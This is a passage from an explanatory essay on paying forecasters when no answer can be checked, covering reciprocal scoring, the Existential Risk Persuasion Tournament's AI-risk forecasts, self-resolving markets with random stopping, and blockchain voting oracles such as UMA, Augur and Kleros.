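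The instructions also contributed to the result. The third group read that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The group without an incentive read that they should give their opinions as they would among friends. People in the third group seem to have followed the advice and researched the questions, because they were not especially good at predicting the panel's forecasts. When asked how many earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more would occur on 30 June, the superforecasters gave a median of 180. The third group's median was 133, close to the ordinary scoring group's 130. This behaviour would be good for a platform, but it might not last once participants had learned what the panel usually forecasts.

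### Two teams forecast the pandemic

The second study used two real groups. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues put about a dozen proven forecasters on each of two teams and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The forecasters also estimated deaths under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, if the government introduced them immediately. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The forecasters worked alone for four days, then shared their reasoning within their team for the rest of the two-week exercise.

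The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

Nobody can check that figure, but the forecasts without any new policy could be checked. The combined median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams that never spoke had both forecast far too few deaths. They had read many of the same epidemiological models and news stories, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

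The ranking could still be right, because it depends only on differences between policies. Later research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have done little. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked first among single policies. Karger and colleagues point out, though, that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

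In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from their beliefs, by 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good predictor of the other team's median, even if it was wrong.

### Very unlikely events

Proxy scoring is especially useful for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Under the $10 quadratic rule, the first expects to earn less than a tenth of a cent more than the second, which is far smaller than the variation due to luck. It would take about 490 independent questions for her expected lead to equal its standard deviation. If the platform instead scores both against a reference group that always says 1%, she gains that same fraction of a cent on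 every question, and the platform can multiply the payments without adding any luck.

In 2025, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring on low-probability events. According to Lehmann, it made forecasts significantly more accurate than asking forecasters without an incentive, and about as accurate as scoring against the outcome. That is encouraging for questions about catastrophes, as long as the reference group's forecast of 1% is roughly right.

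### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of reciprocal scoring so far was in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They used reciprocal scoring as the incentive on long-range questions and also rewarded participants for persuading each other.

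A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes together, and the last two rows show the forecasts for AI alone.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
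| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion.

The pressure to conform may have been tiny, so this doesn't rule out that reciprocal scoring makes people conform. Under the $10 quadratic rule, an expert who says 12% when the superforecasters' median is about 2% loses 10 cents. On extinction, an expert who says 3% loses less than a cent. People who feel strongly about these risks would probably accept such small losses.

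By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
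| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the other group. But the two groups were about equally accurate on short-range questions overall. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The typical participant did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

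The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-range risk, so these results don't show whose view of 2100 to trust. Reciprocal scores had seemed to give a clearer answer, because the participants who did best on them also gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk. Those participants may have been better judges, but they may also have been better at guessing the forecasts of a group that included many superforecasters.

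More questions are due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which makes him the judge. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Objections and replies

The Olympiad forecast shows how scoring forecasters against a group can reward them for repeating the group's error. A forecaster who in 2022 gave a 60% chance to a gold-level performance by July 2025 would have earned $6.67 under the $10 rule if scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%, while someone who copied their figure would have earned the full $10. Scored against what happened, the forecaster would have earned $8.40 and the copier 45 cents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress,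 on benchmarks such as MATH.

Karger and colleagues guard against bias mainly by choosing reference forecasters with strong track records, so that nobody gains by assuming they are wrong. In 2022, the superforecasters had excellent records, but mostly on other subjects. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, not a replacement for checking answers where that is possible.

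A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't may also lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for their example, an obscure foreign newspaper article, but not for a laboratory's internal records. If each person has a 1% chance of learning what is in those records, all 50 miss it 61% of the time, and an employee who knows the truth does better to report what outsiders believe.

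Forecasters have the same incentive to rely on a group's reputation. Someone predicting what "AI experts" or "superforecasters" will say about extinction can skip the research and ask which group worries more. Karger and colleagues argue that superforecasters' leanings are very hard to infer without studying the question itself. That was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, because anyone can look up the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. Karger and colleagues also discuss a variant for subjects with known schools of thought, in which forecasters predict what each school will say. This rewards forecasters for understanding every school but doesn't show which one is right.

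Reciprocal scoring also gives friends on opposite teams a reason to swap forecasts and skip the work. Karger and colleagues propose keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how forecasters reason, and either using more than two teams or scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions and having outside judges rate the written arguments. These measures would make private deals difficult but would do little about a source that both teams consult openly, such as a published Metaculus forecast or the same AI model. If most members of both teams start from that source's estimate, the teams' medians will agree without anyone breaking a rule.

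## Markets that pay out on their own final forecast

Reciprocal scoring separates forecasters into two groups, so neither group's forecast draws on everything the forecasters know. In a self-resolving market, everyone forecasts in a single sequence. Each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts before making her own, and her pay depends on a later one. Later forecasters have more information, so their forecasts should be a better substitute for the missing answer than a randomly chosen peer's.

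### Payment at the closing price

In *Predictocracy* (2007), the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed markets that settle without reference to outside facts. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), takes him to mean the simplest version, in which contracts pay the market's price at some point in time. If the market on AI research closes at 60 cents, every Yes contract pays 60 cents.

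This rule removes a trader's main reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose the price is 30 cents and Ann has evidence that leads her to put the chance of yes at 52%. In an ordinary market, she expects to make 22 cents on each contract she buys and holds, whatever the other traders believe. Under the closing-price rule, she profits only if the price rises before the close. If she expects it to stay at 30 cents, she expects no profit from trading on her evidence. The last person to trade can also set the price that determines their own payout.

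In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) compare the problem to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Lehmann calls a self-resolving market a bubble without a fundamental value.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams still think self-resolving markets could work. Traders want to coordinate, and the question is the only thing they can all be sure they share, so they may end up answering it as if an outside fact would decide it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call this the face-value hypothesis. They point out that stock markets also pay people according to later prices, yet share prices usually respond to news about companies. This comparison is weaker than it looks because shares, unlike Yes contracts in a self-resolving market, entitle their owners to dividends, so a patient investor can earn a return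 even if nobody else comes to agree with her.

### Random stopping and a reference forecaster

Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism, from 2023, is an attempt to give traders a better reason for honesty than convention. It works as follows:

1. The platform publishes a starting forecast, such as 30%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and replaces the current one with her own.
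3. After every forecast, the platform ends the market with a small fixed probability, α.
4. When the market ends, the last person to forecast becomes the reference forecaster.
5. The last k people, including the reference forecaster, receive a flat fee.
6. The platform pays everyone else for moving the forecast toward the final one.

If the forecast was y before Ann arrived, she changed it to q and the final forecast is r, her score is

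r ln(q/y) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − y)).

This is the cross-entropy market score, the average log score she would gain over the previous forecaster, calculated as if the answer were yes with probability r. The table shows the payments at $10 a point for three honest forecasters in the running example, assuming all three arrive early enough to be scored.

| Forecaster | Sign | Change in the forecast | Pay if the final forecast is 90% | Pay if the final forecast is 5% |
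|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Encouraging | 30% to 51.7% | $4.53 | −$3.26 |
| Bob | Discouraging | 51.7% to 40.1% | −$2.07 | $1.92 |
| Carol | Encouraging | 40.1% to 62.6% | $3.54 | −$4.25 |

The payments in each column add up to what one person would have received for moving the forecast from 30% to 62.6%. Apart from the flat fees, the platform therefore never pays more than $12.04 in total, however many people take part.

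Ordinary-looking trades can produce the same payments. Many prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for any trade and raises it as people buy. To move the price from 30% to 51.7%, Ann would buy 9.16 Yes contracts for $3.72. If the final forecast is 90%, each contract pays 90 cents, so she receives $8.25 and makes the same $4.53. In this version, she also covers her possible losses in advance, when she buys the contracts.

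Random stopping and the flat fee both discourage manipulation at the end of the market. If Ann knew she was last and the platform scored her against her own report, she could move the forecast from 30% to 90% and collect $7.94 without any evidence.

### Misleading the people who come later

Even a forecaster in the middle of the sequence can influence the final forecast, which determines her pay. Suppose Ann is first and has a discouraging sign. If she reports honestly, she lowers the forecast to 21.1%. If she claims an encouraging sign, she raises it to 51.7%, and the people after her believe her and build on that figure, which moves the final forecast toward her false report. She also earns more for a large move that the final forecast supports than for a small one.

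| Independent signs that come after Ann's | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for claiming an encouraging sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.75 |
| 3 | $0.20 | $0.32 |
| 4 | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| 12 | $0.20 | −$0.74 |

Telling the truth pays Ann the same in every row because of a general property of Bayesian forecasts. If she tells the truth and later forecasters take it into account, she expects the final forecast to equal her own belief on average, though evidence she hasn't seen could move it either way. If she lies, she expects later evidence to undo some of the lie, and more evidence to undo more of it.

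Hiding Ann's report from the reference forecaster would stop her from misleading anyone, but it would tempt her to understate her evidence, as reciprocal scoring does. Srinivasan and colleagues consider running two separate markets on the same question and scoring each against the other. Ann would then shade her report toward the shared starting point of 30%, because the other market's forecasters haven't seen her sign.

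Plenty of independent evidence also solves this problem, as a large reference group does in reciprocal scoring. The two designs then give equally good incentives, but Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market because each of two markets would collect only half the information.

### What the theorems say

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Forecasters share a common prior and update it by Bayes' rule.
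- Their signals are independent of one another given the true answer.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs, so later forecasters can work out what each person saw from her forecast.
- Forecasters care only about their average pay from the market.

Three numbers then describe the evidence. The first, δ, measures how informative the least informative forecaster's signals are. To calculate it, multiply each signal's probability under yes by its probability under no, take the square root, add up the results and subtract the total from 1. In the running example,

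δ = 1 − √(0.5 × 0.2) − √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.051.

The second number, η, is the smallest probability that any signal has under either answer, which is 0.2 here. The third, τ, measures how much a forecaster's two most similar signals differ in what they imply. Here it is ln(0.5/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.8) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Theorem 1 limits how far Ann's expectation of the final forecast can differ from her own belief. If the reference forecaster has k independent signals that Ann lacks, the difference is at most

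¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

In the example, the limit is 0.94 × 0.949ᵏ, so each additional signal reduces it by about 5%. The limit is 7 percentage points with 49 signals and does not fall below one point until there are 87.

Theorem 4 says how many signals make honesty Ann's best policy, provided the reference forecaster is honest. The number must satisfy

k > ln(A/B) / (−ln(1 − δ)),

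where A = ln((1 − η)/η) × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) and B = 8(τη(1 − η))².

Theorem 6 applies this result to the whole market. If the platform pays the flat fee to at least that many people at the end, honest reporting by everyone is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each forecaster would expect to do worse by misreporting at any point in the sequence, given what she has seen and what she expects of the others.

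If the platform doesn't know τ, it can still choose k so that nobody can gain more than some small amount by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues compute this k numerically and find that it depends far more on δ than on η or the allowed gain.

### Forty-nine more people

For the running example, A is 1.386 × 3.75 ≈ 5.20 and B is 8 × (1.386 × 0.16)² ≈ 0.394. Their ratio is 13.2, whose natural logarithm is 2.581, and −ln(1 − δ) is 0.0527. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives 48.99, so the reference forecaster needs at least 49 signals that Ann doesn't have.

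The number changes sharply with the quality of the evidence:

| Chance of an encouraging sign if yes | Chance if no | Later signals that Theorem 4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 20% | 49 |
| 30% | 20% | 664 |

The theorem's requirement is conservative because it must hold for every pattern of evidence with the same δ, η and τ. In the running example, calculating Ann's expected pay directly shows that four later signs are enough when the current forecast is 30% or 50%, six when it is 10%, and 14 when it is 1%. A platform that knew the exact probabilities could therefore use far fewer than 49 people on a flat fee.

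These figures also show a gap in Theorem 4, which gives a single required number of signs for all forecasts even though the number needed keeps rising as the forecast approaches zero. The proof relies on an inequality that holds only while forecasts stay between η and 1 − η, or 20% and 80% here. For any fixed k, exaggerating is profitable when the forecast is close enough to zero. The gap has little practical effect in the running example, where 49 signs are enough for any forecast between 0.01% and 99.99%, but a designer who applied the formula to markets on very rare events could use too few signs.

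The mechanism is hard to use when few people are informed. With k at 49, a market needs 50 forecasters before it can score one of them. To score about 50 people, Srinivasan and colleagues' rule of thumb sets the stopping probability at 1/(50 + 49), or about 1%. Each person who joins then has a 61% chance of being scored and otherwise receives the flat fee. It may be possible to find 99 people with some independent evidence about a national economy, but the number with independent evidence about how one laboratory does its research could easily be a dozen. Fifty people who have all read the same announcement together contribute only one signal.

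Later forecasters also need a reason to look for evidence. At $10 a point, the first forecaster expects to earn 44 cents from finding and reporting a sign, or 27 cents after allowing for the chance of being paid a flat fee instead. Once the forecast has fallen to 1%, another sign is worth about 2 cents, even to someone who is certain to be scored. The theorems take everyone's signals as given, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of obtaining them to future research. If later forecasters stop looking and repeat the current number, Ann's report is no longer checked against the independent evidence that was supposed to keep her honest.

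### Agreeing on a number

An uninformative equilibrium is still possible, in which everyone repeats 30% regardless of their evidence. But the market scores forecasters on how they change the forecast, so repeating the previous one earns zero. Honest forecasters earn more on average, as long as finding their evidence doesn't cost more than the score is worth. Under most schemes that compare reports on a single question, forecasters would earn more by agreeing to repeat the same forecast than by being honest.

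The first forecaster is the exception. If everyone has agreed on 99%, they earn $11.39 for moving the forecast there from 30%, and the rest earn nothing. The others have no financial reason to prefer this arrangement, but none of them can profit by being the only one to deviate from it.

Scoring everyone against the same reference forecaster prevents a more lucrative agreement among forecasters. A platform could pay people sooner if it instead scored each person against whoever comes a fixed number of places later. But if that number is even, forecasters can agree to alternate between 1% and 99%. Each one then reverses the previous forecast and exactly matches her reference forecaster, earning about $45. If they alternate between 0% and 100%, their scores are infinite. Forecasters could also swap the meanings of yes and no, as in other peer prediction schemes, though Srinivasan and colleagues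 consider this extremely unlikely in practice.

### When forecasters do not believe each other

The assumption of a common prior is important here. Suppose the market stands at 10% and Ann is convinced that the right figure is 90%. In the model, the other forecasters share her prior, so they infer from her report of 90% that she has seen striking evidence, and they update. In a real argument about AI, the next forecaster may think she is wrong and put the number back to 10%.

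If the market also ends at 10%, Ann loses $17.58 and the person who reversed her forecast gains the same amount. With a trustworthy resolver, she would have expected to gain $17.58. An informed minority can therefore expect to profit in an ordinary market and to lose in a self-resolving one, unless it can persuade later traders.

This is a serious problem for disputes over words. Two people who disagree about whether "most of the research work" means hours or ideas may never change each other's minds, however many forecasts they see. The final forecast then depends partly on which of them forecasts last. McCluskey likewise expects such markets to be pointless when traders don't expect later traders to be better informed, and gives the example of how many angels can fit on the head of a pin.

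He sees more promise in questions on which evidence accumulates without ever becoming conclusive. One of his examples is whether a social media site should have suppressed claims in spring 2020 that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. The question still has no agreed answer, but he thinks a random trader today would give a better probability than one in 2020. A market that paid the 2020 traders according to today's forecast would have rewarded them for anticipating what people would learn.

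### Experiments with closing prices

Experiments on self-resolving markets have mostly tested the simple closing-price rule. When Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran theirs in July 2017, they knew of only one earlier experiment, and its results were confidential for national security reasons.

Four students in England and two professionals in Australia took part in the experiment. In each of ten rounds, they were randomly divided into two markets of three. Both markets asked for the probability of drawing a black ball from the same virtual urn, whose mix of black and white balls the traders didn't know. Every minute, the traders learned the colour of a ball drawn at random, until each had seen five draws. One market paid according to the true share of black balls and the other according to its closing price. Each market closed 60 to 120 seconds after the last draw, and the traders didn't know exactly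 when it would close. Each trader started with £10 and could add to it or lose it.

| | Ordinary markets | Self-resolving markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the final price | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| The same, without round 9 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Average volatility | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The whole advantage of the self-resolving markets came from round 9, and in the other nine rounds the two kinds of market were about equally accurate. In round 9, the urn was 28% black, and the self-resolving market closed at 24% while the ordinary one closed at 72%. The traders in the ordinary market may have mixed up the colours, since 72% is almost exactly the share of white balls.

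Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that ten pairs of markets are too few for statistical conclusions. The experiment shows only that traders can behave sensibly under the closing-price rule. In later interviews, four of the six traders could explain how the two payment rules differed. One had traded the same way under both because it wasn't clear what else to do. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability, based on all the draws.

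In a larger study published under the same main title, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) repeated the comparison with people recruited online. The price histories of matching ordinary and self-resolving markets were significantly more alike than those of markets paired at random. Ahlstrom-Vij also found that the two kinds of market were practically equal in average accuracy.

Lehmann's description of the study makes the result less impressive. Participants traded with play money for about ten minutes, and only the most successful trader received a small bonus. Very few passed the test of whether they understood the instructions. If most participants didn't know that the payment rules differed, they had no reason to trade differently.

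An earlier experiment by Christian Slamka and colleagues in 2012 used 78 people and real events. According to Lehmann, it compared an ordinary market with three self-resolving ones, which paid the closing price at a random time, the closing price at a fixed time, or the average price weighted by trading volume. All three did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions none did better than chance. The ordinary market wasn't clearly better than chance on those questions either, so the traders may have had little information for any payment rule to bring out.

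The urn experiments have the opposite weakness, because they tested the method under nearly ideal conditions that forecasts about AI would rarely meet. Every trader had independent evidence, nobody had an interest in the result, and nobody disputed what counted as a black ball.

### Replication markets that closed early

One market has paid traders at its final prices, but it provides no evidence for the method. Forsell and colleagues ran markets on which psychology findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead of the replication results. Lehmann reports that the markets correctly predicted 75% of the results and that none of the participating psychologists objected to the change.

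The traders placed their bets believing that the replications would decide their pay, so they had the same incentives as in an ordinary market. The organisers changed the rule only after the prices reflected the traders' information. The episode suggests that people can accept closing prices as a fair way to settle a market when an answer is late. But if a platform did this regularly, traders would learn to expect it and start predicting the final price instead of the outcome.

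### Bets on how many people will bet

A related design, the Bayesian market, comes closer to testing whether payments that don't depend on a known answer can motivate research. Each person chooses to buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of participants who buy. The platform sets the price and takes the other side of every trade.

In the running example, the price could be 31 cents. Someone with an encouraging sign expects 35.5% of the others to have one too, so if they are honest, she expects to make 4.5 cents by buying. Someone with a discouraging sign expects 26.3% of the others to buy, so she expects to make 4.7 cents by selling. But if everyone agrees to buy regardless of their signs, the asset is worth $1 and each person makes 69 cents at the platform's expense. Unlike the market score, this market doesn't protect against such agreement.

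Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a variation called peer betting. According to Lehmann, participants had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one. They could draw marbles from it as evidence, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. People who bet against their peers drew more marbles than people paid a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the true answer. Drawing more marbles made predictions more accurate.

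Unlike in most experiments in this field, participants in this one received a full explanation of the payments and no hint that honesty was the best strategy. The result is good evidence that people will work for a reward that depends only on others' choices, at least when the task is simple. But in a separate study, a Bayesian market produced no more truthful answers than simply asking people.

None of these experiments combined random stopping with a reference forecaster and the cross-entropy score. Lehmann's May 2025 review describes Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism but lists no test of it. Srinivasan and colleagues named such tests as the most important next step.

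### Traders who want a particular answer

McCluskey's main worry is manipulation. If someone pushes the price too high in a market that an outside fact will settle, other traders can profit by selling to her and waiting for the truth. Under the closing-price rule, those traders lose money if she keeps the price where she wants it until the close. McCluskey concludes that manipulators will sometimes be able to set the price wherever they like.

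He considers Srinivasan and colleagues' design an important improvement. If M of N forecasters are manipulators and the market ends at random, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is M/N. With eight manipulators among 50 forecasters, that chance is 16%. Attracting more honest forecasters lowers it.

This estimate may be too low, because a manipulator doesn't have to report last. In the equilibrium of Theorem 6, forecasters believe any earlier report that an honest person could have made. Suppose the true answer is no and, of 50 forecasters, ten see an encouraging sign and 40 see a discouraging one, which is the average result. If all of them are honest, the final forecast is about 0.003%. If eight of the 40 claim to have seen an encouraging sign, it is 65%, even if the last person is honest. Real forecasters would probably become suspicious, but the more they discount each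 other's reports, the less the honest reports inform the final forecast.

Manifold users raised a similar objection when discussing the paper. The theorems assume that forecasters receive money only from the market, but traders could pay each other to support a price. Srinivasan has replied that this need not be much worse than in ordinary prediction markets, where people can also inflate a price and sell before it falls. Random stopping makes bribery inefficient, since nobody knows whose forecast will be final and a briber might have to pay more than he could win. He also notes that authorities monitor stock markets for such behaviour, which is illegal.

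That is a good answer to someone who manipulates the market for profit. It is less convincing against a laboratory that wants a favourable forecast for publicity and is willing to lose money on its bets. Traders who knew better would profit from those bets in an ordinary market, but in a self-resolving market they profit only if the final forecast returns to the truth.

McCluskey thinks it is reasonable to assume that traders are honest if there is some chance, perhaps a very small one, that an outside fact will settle the market. The assumption is less reasonable if everyone knows that none ever will. A platform could pay traders according to the true answer if it comes to light and according to the final forecast otherwise.

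However, a small chance of a check would not break an established habit of agreement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that auditors will establish the answer, and Ann expects everyone else to keep saying 30%. With her encouraging sign, her best report is 0.05 × 51.7% + 0.95 × 30%, or about 31%. The check gives her a reason to move in the right direction, but only by about one percentage point.

McCluskey would most like to see a market on whether AI will destroy humanity. He expects traders to keep accumulating weak evidence, such as how quickly AI systems improve and how far the leading one pulls ahead of its competitors. If so, forecasts should improve while there is still time to act, and paying today's traders according to later forecasts would reward foresight. But if AI destroyed humanity before anyone learned anything new, no later forecast would reflect the danger. He acknowledges that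 the market would be biased against such scenarios, but would rather have good incentives for some scenarios than for none.

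## Putting the answer to a vote of token holders or jurors

A platform can ask a crowd to vote on the answer after the event and then pay traders in the ordinary way. Several prediction markets on blockchains settle disputes like this. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and programs on it, called contracts, can hold traders' money and pay it out automatically. A contract can't observe events outside the blockchain, so it needs an oracle, a procedure that supplies the outcome. Anyone who controls the oracle can therefore decide who gets paid.

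The people who build voting oracles want no one to control the answer. Anyone can challenge a proposed answer, and voters who back a false one lose some of their own money. UMA, whose oracle settles most kinds of Polymarket question, calls itself a "truth machine" and describes the deposit behind each answer as a bounty for anyone with evidence against it. UMA sets no minimum stake for voting, but it weights each vote by the number of tokens staked.

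Voting also has simpler requirements than peer prediction. It works with a single question, and nobody has to estimate how common encouraging signs are. When a laboratory holds the records and has a stake in the answer, voting is appealing because the laboratory doesn't run it.

*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of such markets, contrasts two designs from 2014. In Truthcoin, token holders voted on outcomes and could lose tokens for voting badly, while a group at Princeton preferred trusted arbiters. Polymarket uses a vote only when somebody disputes an outcome.

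### Truth as a meeting point

Buterin (2014), the programmer who proposed the Ethereum blockchain, made the classic argument for such a vote in *SchellingCoin*. The argument relies on Schelling points, the idea also used to defend reciprocal scoring. Two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list will probably both pick 100,000 if the other numbers look like 59,049 or 132,156. Buterin argued that truth stands out in the same way when strangers have to agree on a fact.

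His scheme for reporting a price works as follows:

1. Each participant submits a hash of her answer, a scrambled code that commits her to the answer without showing it.
2. Once the submissions are in, participants reveal their answers.
3. The contract sorts the answers from lowest to highest.
4. Everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles receives the same reward.

Buterin compared this to police questioning suspects separately. Suspects who tell the truth will give matching stories, while liars have to agree on the details in advance.

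He also listed ways it could fail. Anyone with more than half the votes can set the median alone. Someone with 49% could announce a false value and lead others to report the same value for fear of falling outside the rewarded range. Participants who also hold bets on the price might all shift their answers slightly in the same direction. Rounding the price to two significant digits would make that harder.

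The scheme is a large-scale version of output agreement, in which a player who recognises an Iberian lynx types only "lynx" to match a partner, and it has the same flaw. Suppose a voter has seen a laboratory's internal records and is 90% sure that AI systems do most of its research. The public evidence suggests otherwise, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that most voters will say no. If she is paid for siding with the majority, she should vote no even though she believes the answer is yes. The flaw hardly matters for questions such as the temperature in Berlin, which everyone can look up.

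### How UMA settles a dispute

UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer backed by a deposit unless someone disputes it in time. On Polymarket, the procedure has six steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, it becomes final.
3. A first dispute resets the question, and someone proposes an answer again.
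4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, people argue the case on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of UMA's token who have staked it, meaning locked it up as security, submit hidden votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.
6. An answer wins if the holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens voted for it.

A disputed question takes four to six days in total to resolve, but UMA reports that 99.8% of requests to its oracle end without a vote.

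The reset gives a correct answer a quick second chance after a mistaken dispute. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited the contract linking UMA to Polymarket's newer markets, explains that the first disputed request still goes to a vote. Polymarket ignores the result and follows the replacement request, so the first vote affects only the deposits.

A successful disputer receives part of the losing proposer's deposit. If she receives half, she risks $750 to win $375, so disputing pays only if she is more than two thirds sure that the voters will agree with her. A trader with $50,000 at stake in the market has reason to dispute even if she is much less sure.

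The penalties for voters are smaller. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system at its launch in 2023, a wrong or missed vote costs 0.1% of a voter's stake, and the winning side shares the proceeds. If 80% of the stake backs the winning answer, someone with $10,000 staked gains $2.50 by voting for it and loses $10 by voting otherwise or not voting. That gives her a reason to vote with the others, but little reason to spend hours researching the question. UMA hides the votes so that lazy voters can't copy and dishonest ones can't coordinate, though anyone can read the debate on Discord before voting.

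If somebody disputes a correct answer in good faith, UMA's rules prevent any minority of the stake from overturning or confirming it. Anyone with more than 35% of the stake can block a result by abstaining or voting differently, which rolls the vote over to the next round. At launch, the rules also required votes from at least 5 million tokens and allowed voters to delete a request that had rolled over four times. A false answer that nobody notices for two hours becomes final without a vote.

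Administrators also have some control over the answer, despite the claim that nobody owns it. OpenZeppelin lists several groups that users have to trust, including UMA staff who open and replace requests and administrators who can upgrade the contracts. If UMA's process gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle the market directly. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, adds that UMA's current contracts can restrict proposals to approved addresses, although Polymarket's documentation says that anyone can propose. He also found functions in Polymarket's contract that let administrators pause, reset or manually resolve a question, but he cautions that their existence doesn't show that anyone has used them.

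### Augur and the split into rival versions

Augur, an older prediction market on Ethereum, makes each successive dispute more expensive. Its white paper, by Jack Peterson, Joseph Krug and colleagues, starts with a reporter whom the market's creator has chosen. The reporter states an answer and deposits Augur's token, REP. Anyone who disagrees can back a different answer, alone or with others, by depositing

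2A − 3S,

where A is the total already deposited on all answers and S is the part already on the answer they favour. If the first reporter puts $1,000 worth of tokens on yes, the dispute goes like this:

| Deposit | Answer it backs | Size | Total on yes | Total on no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| First dispute | No | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Second dispute | Yes | $3,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
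| Third dispute | No | $6,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Fourth dispute | Yes | $12,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |

The formula always leaves the latest answer with twice as much deposited on it as the other. If that answer stands, its backers take the losing deposits and make a 50% profit, or less in a later version of Augur that destroys some of the losing deposits. From the third dispute on, each deposit is double the one before, and the twelfth in this example would be about $1.5 million.

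If a single deposit reaches 2.5% of all REP in existence, the token splits. Each possible answer gets its own version of Augur, and holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to the version they choose. They can't move them back. The version that receives the most tokens settles the disputed market and takes over Augur's other open markets.

Someone who mistakenly disputes a correct answer therefore gives its supporters a chance to profit by restoring it. The supporters need somebody to fund the next deposit each time, and in the end they need more tokens than the other side. An attacker with enough tokens can still take the money in the disputed market. But the attacker then holds tokens in a version of Augur where a false answer has just become official, and those tokens lose their value if traders leave.

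### Kleros and juries drawn by lot

UMA and Augur put the final decision to all their token holders, whereas Kleros, an online court on Ethereum, starts with a few jurors:

1. People stake Kleros's token in a court that handles a particular kind of dispute.
2. A contract fills the jury's seats, usually three, by lottery. A person's chance of getting each seat is proportional to her stake.
3. The jurors read the evidence and vote.
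4. A side that loses can pay for an appeal, which goes to a new jury with twice as many seats plus one. The sizes run 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.
5. Jurors in every round who voted for the final ruling share the fees and some of the tokens of those who didn't.

The lottery makes small juries cheap but unreliable, and appeals reduce the role of luck. The table assumes that jurors judge independently.

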